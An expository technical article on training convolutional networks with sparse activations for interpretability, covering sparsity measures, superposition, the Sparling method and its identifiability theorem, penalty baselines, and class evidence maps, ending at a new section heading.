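# Convolutional networks trained for sparse activations, and how they compare with post-hoc interpretation

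## What sparse activations are and why they might make a network readable

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mainly to classify images, that computes its answer in layers. Each layer turns one grid of numbers into another. For a single photograph, one inner layer of an ordinary network can hold tens of thousands of non-zero values, too many for a person to inspect. Some researchers therefore train networks under a constraint that keeps almost all of an inner layer's values at zero. The few non-zero values are called sparse activations, and the researchers hope that a person can inspect each one and say what in the image produced it. Others leave the network unchanged and look for a similarly short description of it after training.

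### From an image to a tensor

A colour image enters the network as a height × width × 3 block of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, such as 3 × 3 × 3. Training sets these weights, which then stay the same for every image. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the sum into one cell of an output grid. It then moves the filter one step and repeats.

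Applying one filter across a layer's whole input produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, which stack into a tensor of height × width × channels. A position is one cell (i, j) of the grid, and an activation is the number m[i, j, c] that the layer outputs at that position in channel c for a given image.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, usually follows the convolution. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). This step produces the exact zeros in a network, so even a network not trained for sparsity has partly sparse activations.

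The next layer takes the whole tensor as its input, and so an activation deep in the network depends on a larger patch of the image than one near the start. That patch is the activation's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width. If layer l has filters of width k_l and moves them in steps of s_l (the stride), then

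r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Suppose a network has two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, then a pooling layer with stride 2 that keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, then a third 3 × 3 convolution. The terms are 2, 2, 1 and 4, so with the added 1 the receptive field is 10 pixels wide.

The size of the receptive field matters because it determines how precisely an activation can be tied to a place in the image. The software library that accompanies the article, *receptive field*, lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a common image classifier whose usual input is only 224 pixels wide. In principle, a single activation at the end of that network can depend on the entire picture. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field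 in a bell curve, and that the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical width. Still, anyone who wants to read an activation as "there is a wheel here" has reason to keep receptive fields small.

### Where the zeros can be

Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A zero weight is zero for every image, while an activation that is zero for one image may be non-zero for the next. A filter with a single non-zero weight outputs a scaled copy of its input, so a dense input gives a dense feature map. But a filter with 27 non-zero weights and a strongly negative bias can produce a feature map that is zero nearly everywhere.

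Each activation belongs to an image, a position, a channel and, through the image, a class. Kinds of activation sparsity differ in which of these are fixed and which are counted over.

- Spatial sparsity: for one image and one channel, few positions are active.
- Channel sparsity: for one image, or for one position in it, few channels are active.
- Sparsity over a dataset: one channel is active on few images. Neuroscientists call this lifetime sparsity, and the count over units for a single input population sparsity.
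- Class-wise sparsity: all the images of one class activate the same small set of channels.

The last definition comes from *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021), in which a channel is active on an image when its average activation over all positions exceeds a threshold. A channel with a strong activation at only one position may therefore count as inactive, although it would count as active if any non-zero value were enough.

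A layer can easily have one of these properties without another. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, and the same one is active on every image while the other 99 never are. The layer is as channel-sparse as it could be, but the active channel is not sparse over the dataset. If that channel's value never varies, it also carries no information about the input image.

### Density and the Hoyer measure

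Density is the fraction of activations in a layer that are not zero. For a layer of height H, width W and C channels,

density = (number of non-zero activations) / (H × W × C)

and sparsity is one minus density. In practice one averages the count over a dataset. Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *SPARLING*, give a sense of how low density can go. One of their test problems uses 100 × 100 images with a ring of digits, on average 4.5 per image. A layer that marked each digit once, with one channel for each of the ten digits, would have 4.5 non-zero values out of 100,000, a density of 0.000045.

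Density counts a tiny non-zero value as much as a huge one, a defect that Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out for all counts of non-zero entries. The count also gives training no gradient to follow, since slightly changing a non-zero value leaves the count unchanged. One can count only values above some threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

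A common alternative comes from Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. For a list x of n numbers,

Hoyer(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The measure is 1 when exactly one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size. Multiplying every entry by a constant changes nothing. As a reference point, Kasioumis and colleagues measured 0.56 at the thirteenth convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard classifier, on a small set of road scenes, and 0.45 on a set of animal photographs, in both cases without any sparsity training.

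According to *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026), the Hoyer measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity. For example, a set of 48 entries with six equal nonzero values and 42 zeros scores 0.76. If one of the six becomes a hundred times larger than the other five, the score rises to 0.99, although the number of zeros hasn't changed.

It also depends on the length of the list. Four copies of those 48 entries laid end to end score 0.70, though the density is still 0.125. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls invariance under such copying inessential. That is true for many purposes, but without it, layers of different sizes are harder to compare. The Gini index, a measure of inequality borrowed from economics, is unchanged by copying, and it was the only one of the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard compared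 that met all six of their criteria.

### One density, two readings

A feature map with 4 × 4 positions and 3 channels has 48 activations. In two example layouts, A and B, six of these equal 1 and the rest equal 0. In layout A, all three channels are active at each of two positions. In layout B, six positions have one active channel each, and each channel is active at two of them.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
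|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Hoyer measure over all 48 values | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Active positions, of 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Active channels at an active position | 3 | 1 |
| Hoyer measure over the 3 values at an active position | 0 | 1 |

A person reading layout A has only two patches of the image to examine, but three channels are active at each. If the channels mean "red", "round" and "shiny", the combination is easy to read. If each combination has its own meaning instead, the reader must learn up to seven meanings, one for each non-empty subset of the three channels. Layout B has six patches to examine, each with a single label, and only three meanings to learn. Layout A makes it easier to see where the evidence is, while layout B makes it easier to see what the evidence consists of. At the same density, one channel could also be active at all six positions, which would read as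 one pattern spread over a region.

The usual whole-tensor scores cannot separate these cases. Hurley and Rickard treat it as a basic requirement that a sparsity measure ignore the order of the entries, and layout B is layout A with its entries shuffled. A sparsity figure therefore means little unless researchers state what they counted and along which axis.

The axis also affects what a model learns. Hoyer worked with matrix factorization, which rebuilds each image as a weighted sum of shared basis images. Using face photographs, he first held the basis images at a sparseness of 0.8 and obtained local parts of faces. When he moved the same constraint to the weights, so that each basis image could contribute substantially to only a few faces, the basis images became global, because each had to account for more of the picture. His method is much simpler than a deep network, but the result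 probably carries over, so requiring each channel to be active on few images may well favour channels that each respond to something large.

### Why fewer activations might be easier to read

The simplest argument for sparse activations is that they leave a reader fewer numbers to examine. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 outputs 14 × 14 × 512 values for a standard image, or about 100,000. At a density of one half, about 50,000 of them are nonzero; at 0.0001, about ten are. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological finding that people can handle at most seven, give or take two, items at once, and a density of 0.0001 brings the layer close to that limit. Her own examples are mostly sparse in another sense, since the whole model has few terms, such as a list of three rules. A network with sparse activations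 is still large, but it resembles the logical models she also mentions, where the complete model is big but the explanation of any single decision is short.

Another argument concerns what each channel means. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers who examined single channels and neurons in trained networks found that many were polysemantic, meaning that the same unit responds to several unrelated patterns. If a channel is active for both cat faces and car bonnets, knowing that it is active isn't enough to tell which of them the network has detected.

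The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a model to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but rare features are seldom present at the same time, and the ReLU can filter out small errors.

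A feature in superposition is a direction that runs across several channels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that one coordinate can then overlap with several meaningful directions. In convolutional layers, however, the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to align with individual channels. In the early layers of the classifier InceptionV1, many units correspond cleanly to features such as curves. This alignment isn't guaranteed, and when there are many more features than channels, some features must share channels. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

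Sparse features, meaning patterns that are rare in the data, encourage superposition, but sparse activations, meaning few active channels, discourage it because a feature spread over many channels needs many of them active at once. If a layer may have only one active channel at each position, it cannot represent a pattern with a combination of channels, so each pattern has to use a single channel.

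Sparse activations do not guarantee that each channel responds to only one pattern. If at most one of C channels is active at each position, a position can be in only C + 1 on-or-off states, compared with 2^C when any combination is allowed. When the task requires more patterns than there are channels, the network must either drop some patterns or use one channel for two patterns that never occur at the same place, which makes that channel polysemantic even though it is very sparse.

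A deeper weakness is that a sparsity constraint doesn't require channels to represent anything people would recognise. A channel that fires on one image in ten thousand might respond to bicycle bells, a camera artefact, or a texture that has no name. Elhage and colleagues decline to define a feature as something humans understand for much this reason, since a network that predicts how proteins fold could depend on a chemical structure no chemist has yet described. Kasioumis and colleagues present the claim that rarely active units are easier to interpret as a hypothesis, and Rudin herself says that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others. Sparsity leaves few enough active channels to inspect, but whether they represent anything nameable has to be tested in each network.

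### Building sparsity in, or looking for it afterwards

One can apply these arguments by training a network to have sparse activations. The resulting model is inherently interpretable if its explanation is part of the computation that produces its output. A post-hoc method instead explains a network after training and has no influence on that training.

Rudin makes the best-known case for the first route. She argues that a separate explanation of a model cannot be completely faithful, meaning that it cannot fully match what the model's output depends on. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs can be wrong about what they depend on. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending.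 Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the fit depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it.

For images, Rudin discusses saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a classification. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin also denies that interpretability must make a model less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. For computer vision, she claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. She concedes that constrained models take more computation and expertise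 to build.

Her argument is strongest against post-hoc methods that use a second model to imitate a network's outputs. It is weaker against methods that take the network's own activations and check what happens when someone alters them, though it still applies wherever those methods only approximate the activations. It also applies partly to sparse layers, because the layers before a sparse layer are still an ordinary deep network, and a person must still infer from examples what each channel detects. The sparsity constraint does ensure that everything after the sparse layer depends on the few values a reader can see, provided no other path bypasses that layer.

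The case for interpreting a network after training is mostly practical. The network already exists, often at great expense, and analysing it leaves it unchanged, so it needs no retraining and loses no accuracy. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the analysis to find features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) argues that if a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions out of many, signal-processing methods can recover those directions, under conditions that include sufficient sparsity of the features. The current tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. The paper also cites earlier work in which linear combinations of units in convolutional networks captured coherent features better, on average, than single units did.

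Training a network from the start so that each unit has one meaning has proved hard. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that superposition lets a model represent more concepts with limited compute, and suggests that forcing one meaning per unit may stay impractical until far more compute is available. That judgement is about networks in general, and the extra training may be practical for a much smaller task, such as training a classifier with a handful of classes and one constrained layer.

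## Forcing an intermediate layer to be almost empty: the Sparling method

Sparling is a method for training a network with one constrained layer of this kind. Gupta and colleagues released a first version in 2023 and presented the final one in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method reduces the density of an inner layer to as few as five non-zero values in 100,000. It trains only on inputs and correct answers, without labels for what the inner layer should contain.

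The main test problem, DigitCircle, uses the rings of digits described in the previous section. Each noisy image contains three to six different digits, and the network must list them counterclockwise, starting from the smallest, for example as 072634. Gupta and colleagues use the word "motif" for a local pattern that the answer depends on, so the motifs here are the digits. If training works as they hope, the sparse layer marks each digit once, at its position and in a channel used only for that digit.

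### A local detector and an unrestricted predictor

A Sparling network has two parts. A detector g turns the image x into a sparse tensor m = g(x), and a predictor h turns m into the answer, y = h(m). The predictor receives only m, so any information it uses about the image must pass through this sparse bottleneck.

For DigitCircle, the detector has eight 3 × 3 convolutions in four residual units. Each unit is a pair of layers with a shortcut that adds the pair's input to its output. Each value in the detector's output therefore depends on a patch 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 pixels wide. The detector uses 512 channels internally and reduces them to 10 at the end, to match the ten digits. The predictor's answer, however, can depend on every position at once, because it pools the tensor, processes each row with a recurrent network and combines the rows in a transformer, the architecture behind language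 models.

Sparsity alone would not make the layer readable without a limit on the detector's receptive field. A detector whose receptive field covered the whole image could in principle compute the answer itself and encode it in the position of a single active value, since DigitCircle has 32,748 possible answers and the layer has 100,000 cells. That layer would be sparser than one that marks every digit, but nobody could read it. With a receptive field of 17 pixels, each position depends on only a small part of the ring, so the detector has to pass on local evidence and leave the ordering to the predictor.

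Locality also makes the layer more useful as an explanation. Whether a position is active depends only on its own patch, because the thresholds stay fixed after training. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with saliency maps and attention weights, where a change elsewhere in the image can alter the importance of a region. In Sparling, a patch that produces only zeros gives the predictor the same zeros regardless of the rest of the image. Those zeros do indicate that the patch holds no digit, but each one carries very little information because nearly every cell is zero.

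### The threshold layer

The last step of the detector creates the zeros. For a value z in channel c, the layer outputs

Sparse(z) = ReLU(z − t_c)

where t_c is the channel's threshold. A value below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it keeps only the excess. An ordinary ReLU with a trainable bias computes the same function, so what is new is how Sparling sets t_c.

It sets the threshold from the data. For each batch of training images, it looks at all the values in a channel and finds the level that only a fraction δ of them exceed, where δ is the target density. This level is the (1 − δ) quantile, q. The threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards it:

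t_n = 0.9 · t_(n−1) + 0.1 · q(z_n, 1 − δ)

A DigitCircle batch has 10 images, so each channel has 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 values. At a density of 0.000045, the quantile separates the top four or five values from the rest. A single batch gives only a noisy estimate of such an extreme quantile, and the moving average smooths out the noise. A batch's influence on the threshold halves after about seven batches.

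Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the error, does not touch t_c. If it could, training would tend to lower the threshold, since letting more values through usually helps the predictor. Scaling up all the values doesn't get around the constraint either, because the quantile rises with them. The target holds on average over the data and not for each image, so an image with six digits can have twice as many active values as one with three. (Top-k activations, which a later section covers, keep the same number for every image.)

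Batch normalisation comes just before the threshold. It subtracts a channel's mean over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Without it, none of nine networks really learned the task. The best had an end-to-end error of 71% in the paper's final version, which scores answers by edit distance and so gives partial credit for partly correct sequences. The first version counts a sequence as wrong if any digit is wrong, and by that measure the best network failed on 99.35% of images. The documentation for Gupta and colleagues' Python package calls batch normalisation "absolutely necessary for performance".

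The probable reason is that normalisation lets gradients reach the masked values. Changing a value below the threshold leaves the layer's output unchanged, so a plain threshold layer passes no gradient back through it. At the final density, this applies to 99.995% of the values. With batch normalisation, however, every active value also depends on the mean and standard deviation of its whole channel. Changing a masked value therefore shifts the active values slightly, so some gradient reaches it. Gupta and colleagues believe this is what happens, but they did not test it separately from the overall effect.

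Each channel has its own threshold, which forces all channels to the same density. Gupta and colleagues also tried one threshold for the whole layer, so that the channels' densities could differ as long as they averaged δ. With the single threshold, some channels represented several digits. These networks confused digits much more often and had a higher end-to-end error, although fewer of their active values lay away from any digit.

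Giving every channel the same density suits DigitCircle, where all ten digits are about equally common. If one pattern were a hundred times as common as another, the rare pattern's channel would presumably have to respond to other things as well to reach the required density. Spare channels should help, because several of them can then represent the common pattern. In LaTeX-OCR, a task with typeset formulas, Gupta and colleagues used more channels than there were kinds of symbol, and merged the channels that stood for the same symbol when they analysed the results.

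### Lowering the density in steps

A DigitCircle network that starts at its final density doesn't learn. Almost every value is zero, and the few that exceed the threshold are close to random at first, so the predictor gets no useful information. Gupta and colleagues started networks at the final density and at the one just before it, and these ended with errors of 68% and 71%.

Sparling therefore starts with a denser layer and thins it out during training. The DigitCircle experiments used this procedure:

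1. Set a target accuracy T, at first 100%.
2. Train on 20,000 batches (200,000 images). Over that time, lower T steadily by two percentage points.
3. Measure the accuracy A on separate validation images.
4. If A is higher than T, multiply the density by 0.75 and set T equal to A.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose a network quickly reaches 91% accuracy and stays there. At the fifth check, T has fallen to 90%, so the density drops by a quarter and T goes back up to 91%. If the network recovers to at least its old accuracy by the next check, when T is 89%, the density drops again. If the cut damaged the network badly, T keeps falling by two points per check until it is below the network's accuracy. The network therefore gets more time to adapt after a harmful cut.

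The number of cuts from full density down to one active value per digit is

ln(0.000045) / ln(0.75) ≈ 34.8

After 34 cuts the density is about 0.0000565, or 5.7 active values per image. After 35 it is about 0.0000424, or 4.2 values, which is too few to mark all the digits in an average image. The first version reports results at 1.5 and 1.1 times the minimum density, which are also about one cut apart. A run that starts at a density of 0.1, as in the usage example for the Python package, needs only 27 cuts to reach the lower density. With one check per 200,000 images, 35 cuts take at least seven million training images. A program generates the images for DigitCircle, but a collection of photographs would have to be reused many times.

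The procedure never stops by itself, because T keeps falling until the accuracy exceeds it, which triggers another cut in density. One training run therefore yields a series of networks with lower and lower densities, from which the user can choose. The Python package also lets the user set a minimum for T.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that gradual thinning works because raising the threshold removes the smallest active values first, and those are more likely to be wrong than right. When the layer is still fairly dense, most of its active values lie on no digit, but where several fall on the same digit, the largest is usually already in the right channel.

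### When low error implies correct motifs

Training rewards only correct answers, so there is no obvious reason why the active values should mark digits. Low density alone doesn't guarantee it. Gupta and colleagues derive a bound on how much information about the image the sparse layer can carry:

information ≤ S · C · (H(δ) + η · δ)

Here S is the number of positions, C the number of channels, H(δ) the entropy in bits of an event with probability δ, and η the number of bits used to encode the size of an active value. Sorting the active values into 16 size classes barely changed the accuracy, so η can be set to 4. For DigitCircle at its minimum density, the bound comes to about 90 bits per image, while picking out one of the 32,748 possible answers takes 15 bits. The layer could therefore encode the answer in ways very different from "one value per digit".

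The Motif Identifiability Theorem gives conditions under which any other code must produce wrong answers. It rests on three assumptions about the data.

- Non-Overlapping: motifs never occur so close together that the areas around them overlap.
- Motif-Sufficiency: once it is settled which motifs are where, the appearance of each motif's patch is independent of the other patches and of the background. The background also has the same statistics everywhere in the image.
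- α-Motif-Necessity: deleting a motif, or exchanging it for another kind, changes the correct answer and produces an arrangement that also occurs in the data. This has to hold for at least a share α of the data.

Let δ* be the density of the true motifs. Let E(h ∘ g) be the share of inputs that the network answers wrongly, and E_m(g) the motif error. A motif counts as correct if exactly one active value covers it and that value is in the right channel, under the most favourable matching of channels to kinds of motif. Then, for any local detector g with density δ* and any predictor h,

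if E(h ∘ g) < ε, then E_m(g) < k · ε

for every ε > 0, where k is a constant that depends on the task. In words, a network with the right density and few wrong answers must also have few wrong motifs.

The proof starts from a detector that gets many motifs wrong. On average it has as many active values as there are motifs, so each value that falls on the background, or on a motif that already has one, leaves another motif uncovered. It follows by counting that the detector must either miss some kind of motif often or use one channel for two kinds.

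Suppose the detector often misses the digit 7. Then some pairs of images that differ only in having a 7 or plain background at one place produce the same sparse tensor. The predictor gives both images the same answer, but the correct answers differ, so it gets at least one wrong. If 3 and 8 share a channel, the same happens with two images that differ only in having a 3 or an 8 at one place. Non-Overlapping and Motif-Sufficiency ensure that the detector's error rate doesn't depend on the rest of the image, so the errors can't all fall on images where they do no harm. Necessity ensures that both images in such a pair are common enough to matter.

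An example from Gupta and colleagues shows why images with and without a motif both have to be common. If 99.99% of a task's images contain a certain motif and have the answer "A", a network that always answers "A" with a completely empty sparse layer is wrong on one image in 10,000, yet it misses every motif. Image classification allows a milder form of this shortcut, because an empty layer can stand for one of the classes.

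The constant k is

k = 16 · N_max² · |Δ| · n(n − 1) / (N · α²)

where N is the average number of motifs per image, N_max the average number of the most common kind, n the number of channels, and |Δ| the number of positions in the area around a motif. DigitCircle has N = 4.5, N_max = 0.45 and n = 10. A 17-pixel receptive field gives an area of 33 × 33 positions, and Gupta and colleagues put α above 0.25. With α = 0.25, k is about 1.1 million, and even with α = 1 it would be about 70,000. At the larger value, a guarantee of less than 10% motif error requires fewer than one wrong answer in eleven million images.

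No network in the experiments comes near that. The theorem shows that, if the density is right, motif errors must approach zero as the end-to-end error does, but it guarantees nothing useful at realistic error rates. It also doesn't show that training will find a network with low error. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether Sparling locates motifs in practice.

### Three synthetic tasks

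Gupta and colleagues used tasks whose true motifs they knew, so they could compare the sparse layer with those motifs after training. They trained nine networks on each task, with different random seeds.

| | DigitCircle | LaTeX-OCR | AudioMNISTSequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Noisy image of 3–6 digits | Image of a typeset formula | Noisy recording of 5–10 spoken digits |
| Answer | Digits, counterclockwise | LaTeX code for the formula | Digits, in order |
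| Receptive field | 17 × 17 pixels | 65 × 65 pixels | 33 time steps |
| Average training time | 4 hours | 14 days | 5 days |
| Edits with the expected effect | 99.3% | 86.1% | 93.4% |

Three measures describe how well the layer matches the true motifs. The false positive error is the share of active values that fall outside every motif, and the false negative error is the share of motifs that no active value covers. The confusion error is the share of covered motifs whose largest active value is in the wrong channel. All three averaged below 10% on every task, except for the false negative error on LaTeX-OCR.

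On DigitCircle, the averages were 1.48% false positives, 0.42% false negatives and 1.16% confusion. The runs varied a lot. In the first version, eight of the nine networks had false positive and confusion errors below 1%, so one poor run accounts for most of the average. These networks had about 10% more active values than there were digits. In the examples that Gupta and colleagues show, most of the extra values were second values on a digit that already had one, and the same channel represented the digit 6 in every image that contained it.

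Active values can match the digits without the predictor using them as a reader would expect. Gupta and colleagues therefore edited the sparse layer directly and checked whether the answer changed to match the edit. Editing the layer gives stronger evidence for the explanation than the match alone, because it tests what the output depends on. The table shows the success rates. On LaTeX-OCR the rate was 86.1%, so about one edit in seven didn't have the expected effect.

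The spoken-digit recordings also show how well the detector generalizes to new speakers, since the training recordings came from 51 speakers and the test recordings from nine others. On single digits, the detector's error was 5.41% for the training speakers and 8.01% for the new ones. A network that Gupta and colleagues trained directly on labelled single digits had errors of 0.61% and 4.28%. On DigitCircle, direct training reduces the error from 1.24% to 0.01%. Motif labels are therefore still a large advantage, though Sparling is meant for cases where nobody has them.

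### Where the assumptions fail

On LaTeX-OCR, the networks mainly missed the motifs for fraction bars and parentheses, and in some runs plus signs. In the network whose errors Gupta and colleagues examined in detail, no channel responded to fraction bars. Fraction bars violate the necessity assumption, since the network can write the correct code without detecting them. This is presumably because one expression above another already implies a fraction. When Gupta and colleagues left parentheses and plus signs out of a test on single symbols, the error fell from 6.55% to 2.96%.

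These omissions are errors only if the sparse layer is supposed to list everything in the image. A layer with no fraction bar may still be a correct account of what the network uses. Similarly, if a photograph classifier can recognise cars by their wheels alone, its sparse layer may show no windscreens even when the photograph contains them.

RNA splicing breaks the other two assumptions. In splicing, a cell cuts sections out of an RNA molecule, and the cutting points depend partly on proteins that bind to short sites along it. Gupta and colleagues trained four networks to predict the cutting points and compared the active values with the binding sites. They left out the sites at the cuts themselves because a network can find those trivially from the answers. The networks assigned sites to the right channels more often than a random baseline and had fewer false positives, but they missed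 more sites, probably because they placed several active values on the same site. They performed much worse than networks did on the three synthetic tasks. In earlier work on splicing, the group had needed separate models of where proteins bind.

Ordinary photographs are probably closer to the splicing data than to DigitCircle. The parts of an object touch and overlap, one wheel makes a second likely, and a road in the background makes both more likely, so the theorem doesn't cover such data. A Sparling layer in a photograph classifier might still detect real parts, as it detected some real binding sites, but someone would have to check each channel.

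### How sparse the layer has to be

Density falls during training, so each run also shows how the errors vary with density. As the layer gets sparser, false positives fall and false negatives rise, as expected with fewer active values. The end-to-end error also rises, since less information reaches the predictor, but the confusion error falls substantially. On the synthetic tasks, the confusion error was often much higher at only two or three times the final density. A layer that is already quite sparse may therefore be much harder to read than one close to the minimum density.

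Training is also least stable near the minimum. In the first version, the DigitCircle networks consistently gave wrong answers less than 5% of the time at 1.5 times the minimum density, but results varied much more between runs at 1.1 times. Gupta and colleagues recommend training several networks and keeping the one with the lowest validation error, because networks with fewer wrong answers also tended to have less confusion at the same density. The false positive error showed no such relationship. This advice only helps in choosing between runs at a given density, since within a run the denser networks give better answers but have more confused channels.

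### Why penalties did not reach this density

The more familiar way to get sparse activations is to add a penalty to the training loss. An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values, which pushes each activation towards zero unless it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it adds. Gupta and colleagues tried this on DigitCircle, replacing the Sparling layer with batch normalisation and an ordinary ReLU and keeping everything else unchanged.

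| | L1, λ = 0.1 | L1, λ = 1 | L1, λ = 2 | L1, λ = 5 | L1, λ = 10 | Sparling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 37% | 4.6% | 0.021% | 0.031% | 0.028% | 0.005% |
| Active values per image | 37,000 | 4,600 | 21 | 31 | 28 | 5 |
| End-to-end error | 0.68% | 2.85% | 70.31% | 75.00% | 73.20% | 0.74% |
| False positive error | 99.99% | 99.90% | 91.25% | 95.99% | 97.63% | 1.48% |
| False negative error | 0.00% | 0.00% | 58.09% | 73.12% | 84.51% | 0.42% |
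| Confusion error | 50.34% | 47.84% | 45.65% | 50.85% | 33.82% | 1.16% |

With a weak L1 penalty, the network solves the task but leaves thousands of values active. As the penalty weight λ increases, the network stops learning the task somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 2, and even then it has at least four times as many active values as the Sparling network. Sparling has about five active values per image and makes only slightly more errors than the L1 network with 37,000.

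Both networks can represent the same functions, so the difference must come from training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may be too weak a training signal at these densities. Timing is another likely cause, because a strong penalty removes most activations before the detector has learned anything. Starting Sparling at its final density does the same, and those networks end with about the same error as the ones with a strong penalty. Each L1 network also seems to have had a fixed λ throughout, whereas Sparling tightened its constraint gradually, so the comparison doesn't show how well a gradually increasing penalty would do. Someone could test this with the L1 layer in the Python package, whose penalty scales with the density.

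The other penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A sigmoid function squeezed each activation into the range from 0 to 1, and the penalty grew as the mean activation moved away from a target set for 99.995% sparsity. To obtain exact zeros, Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from each value after the sigmoid and applied a ReLU. The density never fell below 0.1%, or 100 active values per image, even with a penalty weight of 100,000 and three million training steps.

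These failures occurred at extreme sparsity on one task. According to Gupta and colleagues, such penalties typically reach a sparsity of 50% to 90%, and someone who needs no more than that has less reason to use the more complicated method.

### The accuracy gap and the retraining step

Sparling networks tend to have a higher end-to-end error than the same networks without the sparsity constraint. At every position, activations below the threshold are set to zero, so if a blurred 7 produces an activation just below it, the predictor receives no signal from that digit.

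Gupta and colleagues recover most of the difference by retraining. They remove the bottleneck from a trained Sparling network, freeze the detector's weights and train the predictor further until it stops improving. The resulting networks perform about as well as, or slightly worse than, networks that never had the constraint. Since the detector stays the same, its few output channels must already contain most of what the task needs, and the thresholding must cause most of the drop in performance.

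The predictor's input, however, is very different. Before retraining, the predictor received about five active values per image. Without the threshold it receives z itself, which for DigitCircle means ten values at each of 10,000 positions, nearly all of them non-zero. A reader can still apply the old thresholds to z and obtain the same map of digits, but the answer can now depend on values the map doesn't show. The retrained predictor may use the blurred 7, which would be harmless, but it may also use small values scattered over the background. The success rates from the edit test apply only to the network with its threshold in place.

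Quoting the retrained network's accuracy next to explanations from the sparse one would therefore be misleading. Someone who wants the extra accuracy could run both networks and compare their answers for each image. If the answers match, the active values are at least sufficient for the sparse network to reach that answer. Otherwise, the retrained network has probably used something that the sparse layer leaves out, and the explanation shouldn't be trusted for that image. Another option is to keep the threshold and retrain only the predictor. The explanation would remain complete, but accuracy would probably improve less because the predictor would still have only the same few values to use.

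## Training sparse maps of class evidence in place of heat maps

A Sparling network shows which patterns its detector found, but not how its predictor combines them into an answer. Placing the sparse layer at the end of the network solves this, because the network then only averages the layer's values to get its answer. Each value is a score for one class at one position, and the values for one class form its class evidence map. Researchers have tried this mainly on medical images, where a diagnosis may depend on a few small spots and a doctor wants to know which ones. The usual alternative is a heat map, which a post-hoc method draws over the image to show which regions influenced a trained network's answer.

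### Swapping the average and the weights

Many classifiers, ResNet-50 among them, end with two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class in question and adds up the products. With N × N positions, the score of class c is

score_c = Σ_d w_dc · (1/N²) · Σ_ij F_d[i, j]

where F_d[i, j] is the activation of channel d at position (i, j), and w_dc is the weight of channel d for class c. Both steps consist only of additions and multiplications by constants, so their order doesn't matter. Applying the weights first gives

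A_c[i, j] = Σ_d w_dc · F_d[i, j]

score_c = (1/N²) · Σ_ij A_c[i, j]

and A_c is the class evidence map. A convolution with 1 × 1 filters, one per class, computes it directly. If the linear layer has a bias, the same constant goes into every cell.

Take a 2 × 2 map with two features, whose weights for the class "diseased" are 2 and −1.

| Position | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Evidence for "diseased" |
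|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the usual order, the network averages the features first and gets 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1. In the new order, it averages the evidence and gets (8 − 2 + 2 − 4) / 4 = 1. The score is the same, but the averages 1.5 and 2 don't show where the features were. The evidence map shows that the top left corner counts most in favour of disease and the bottom right corner most against it.

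### The same map from an ordinary network

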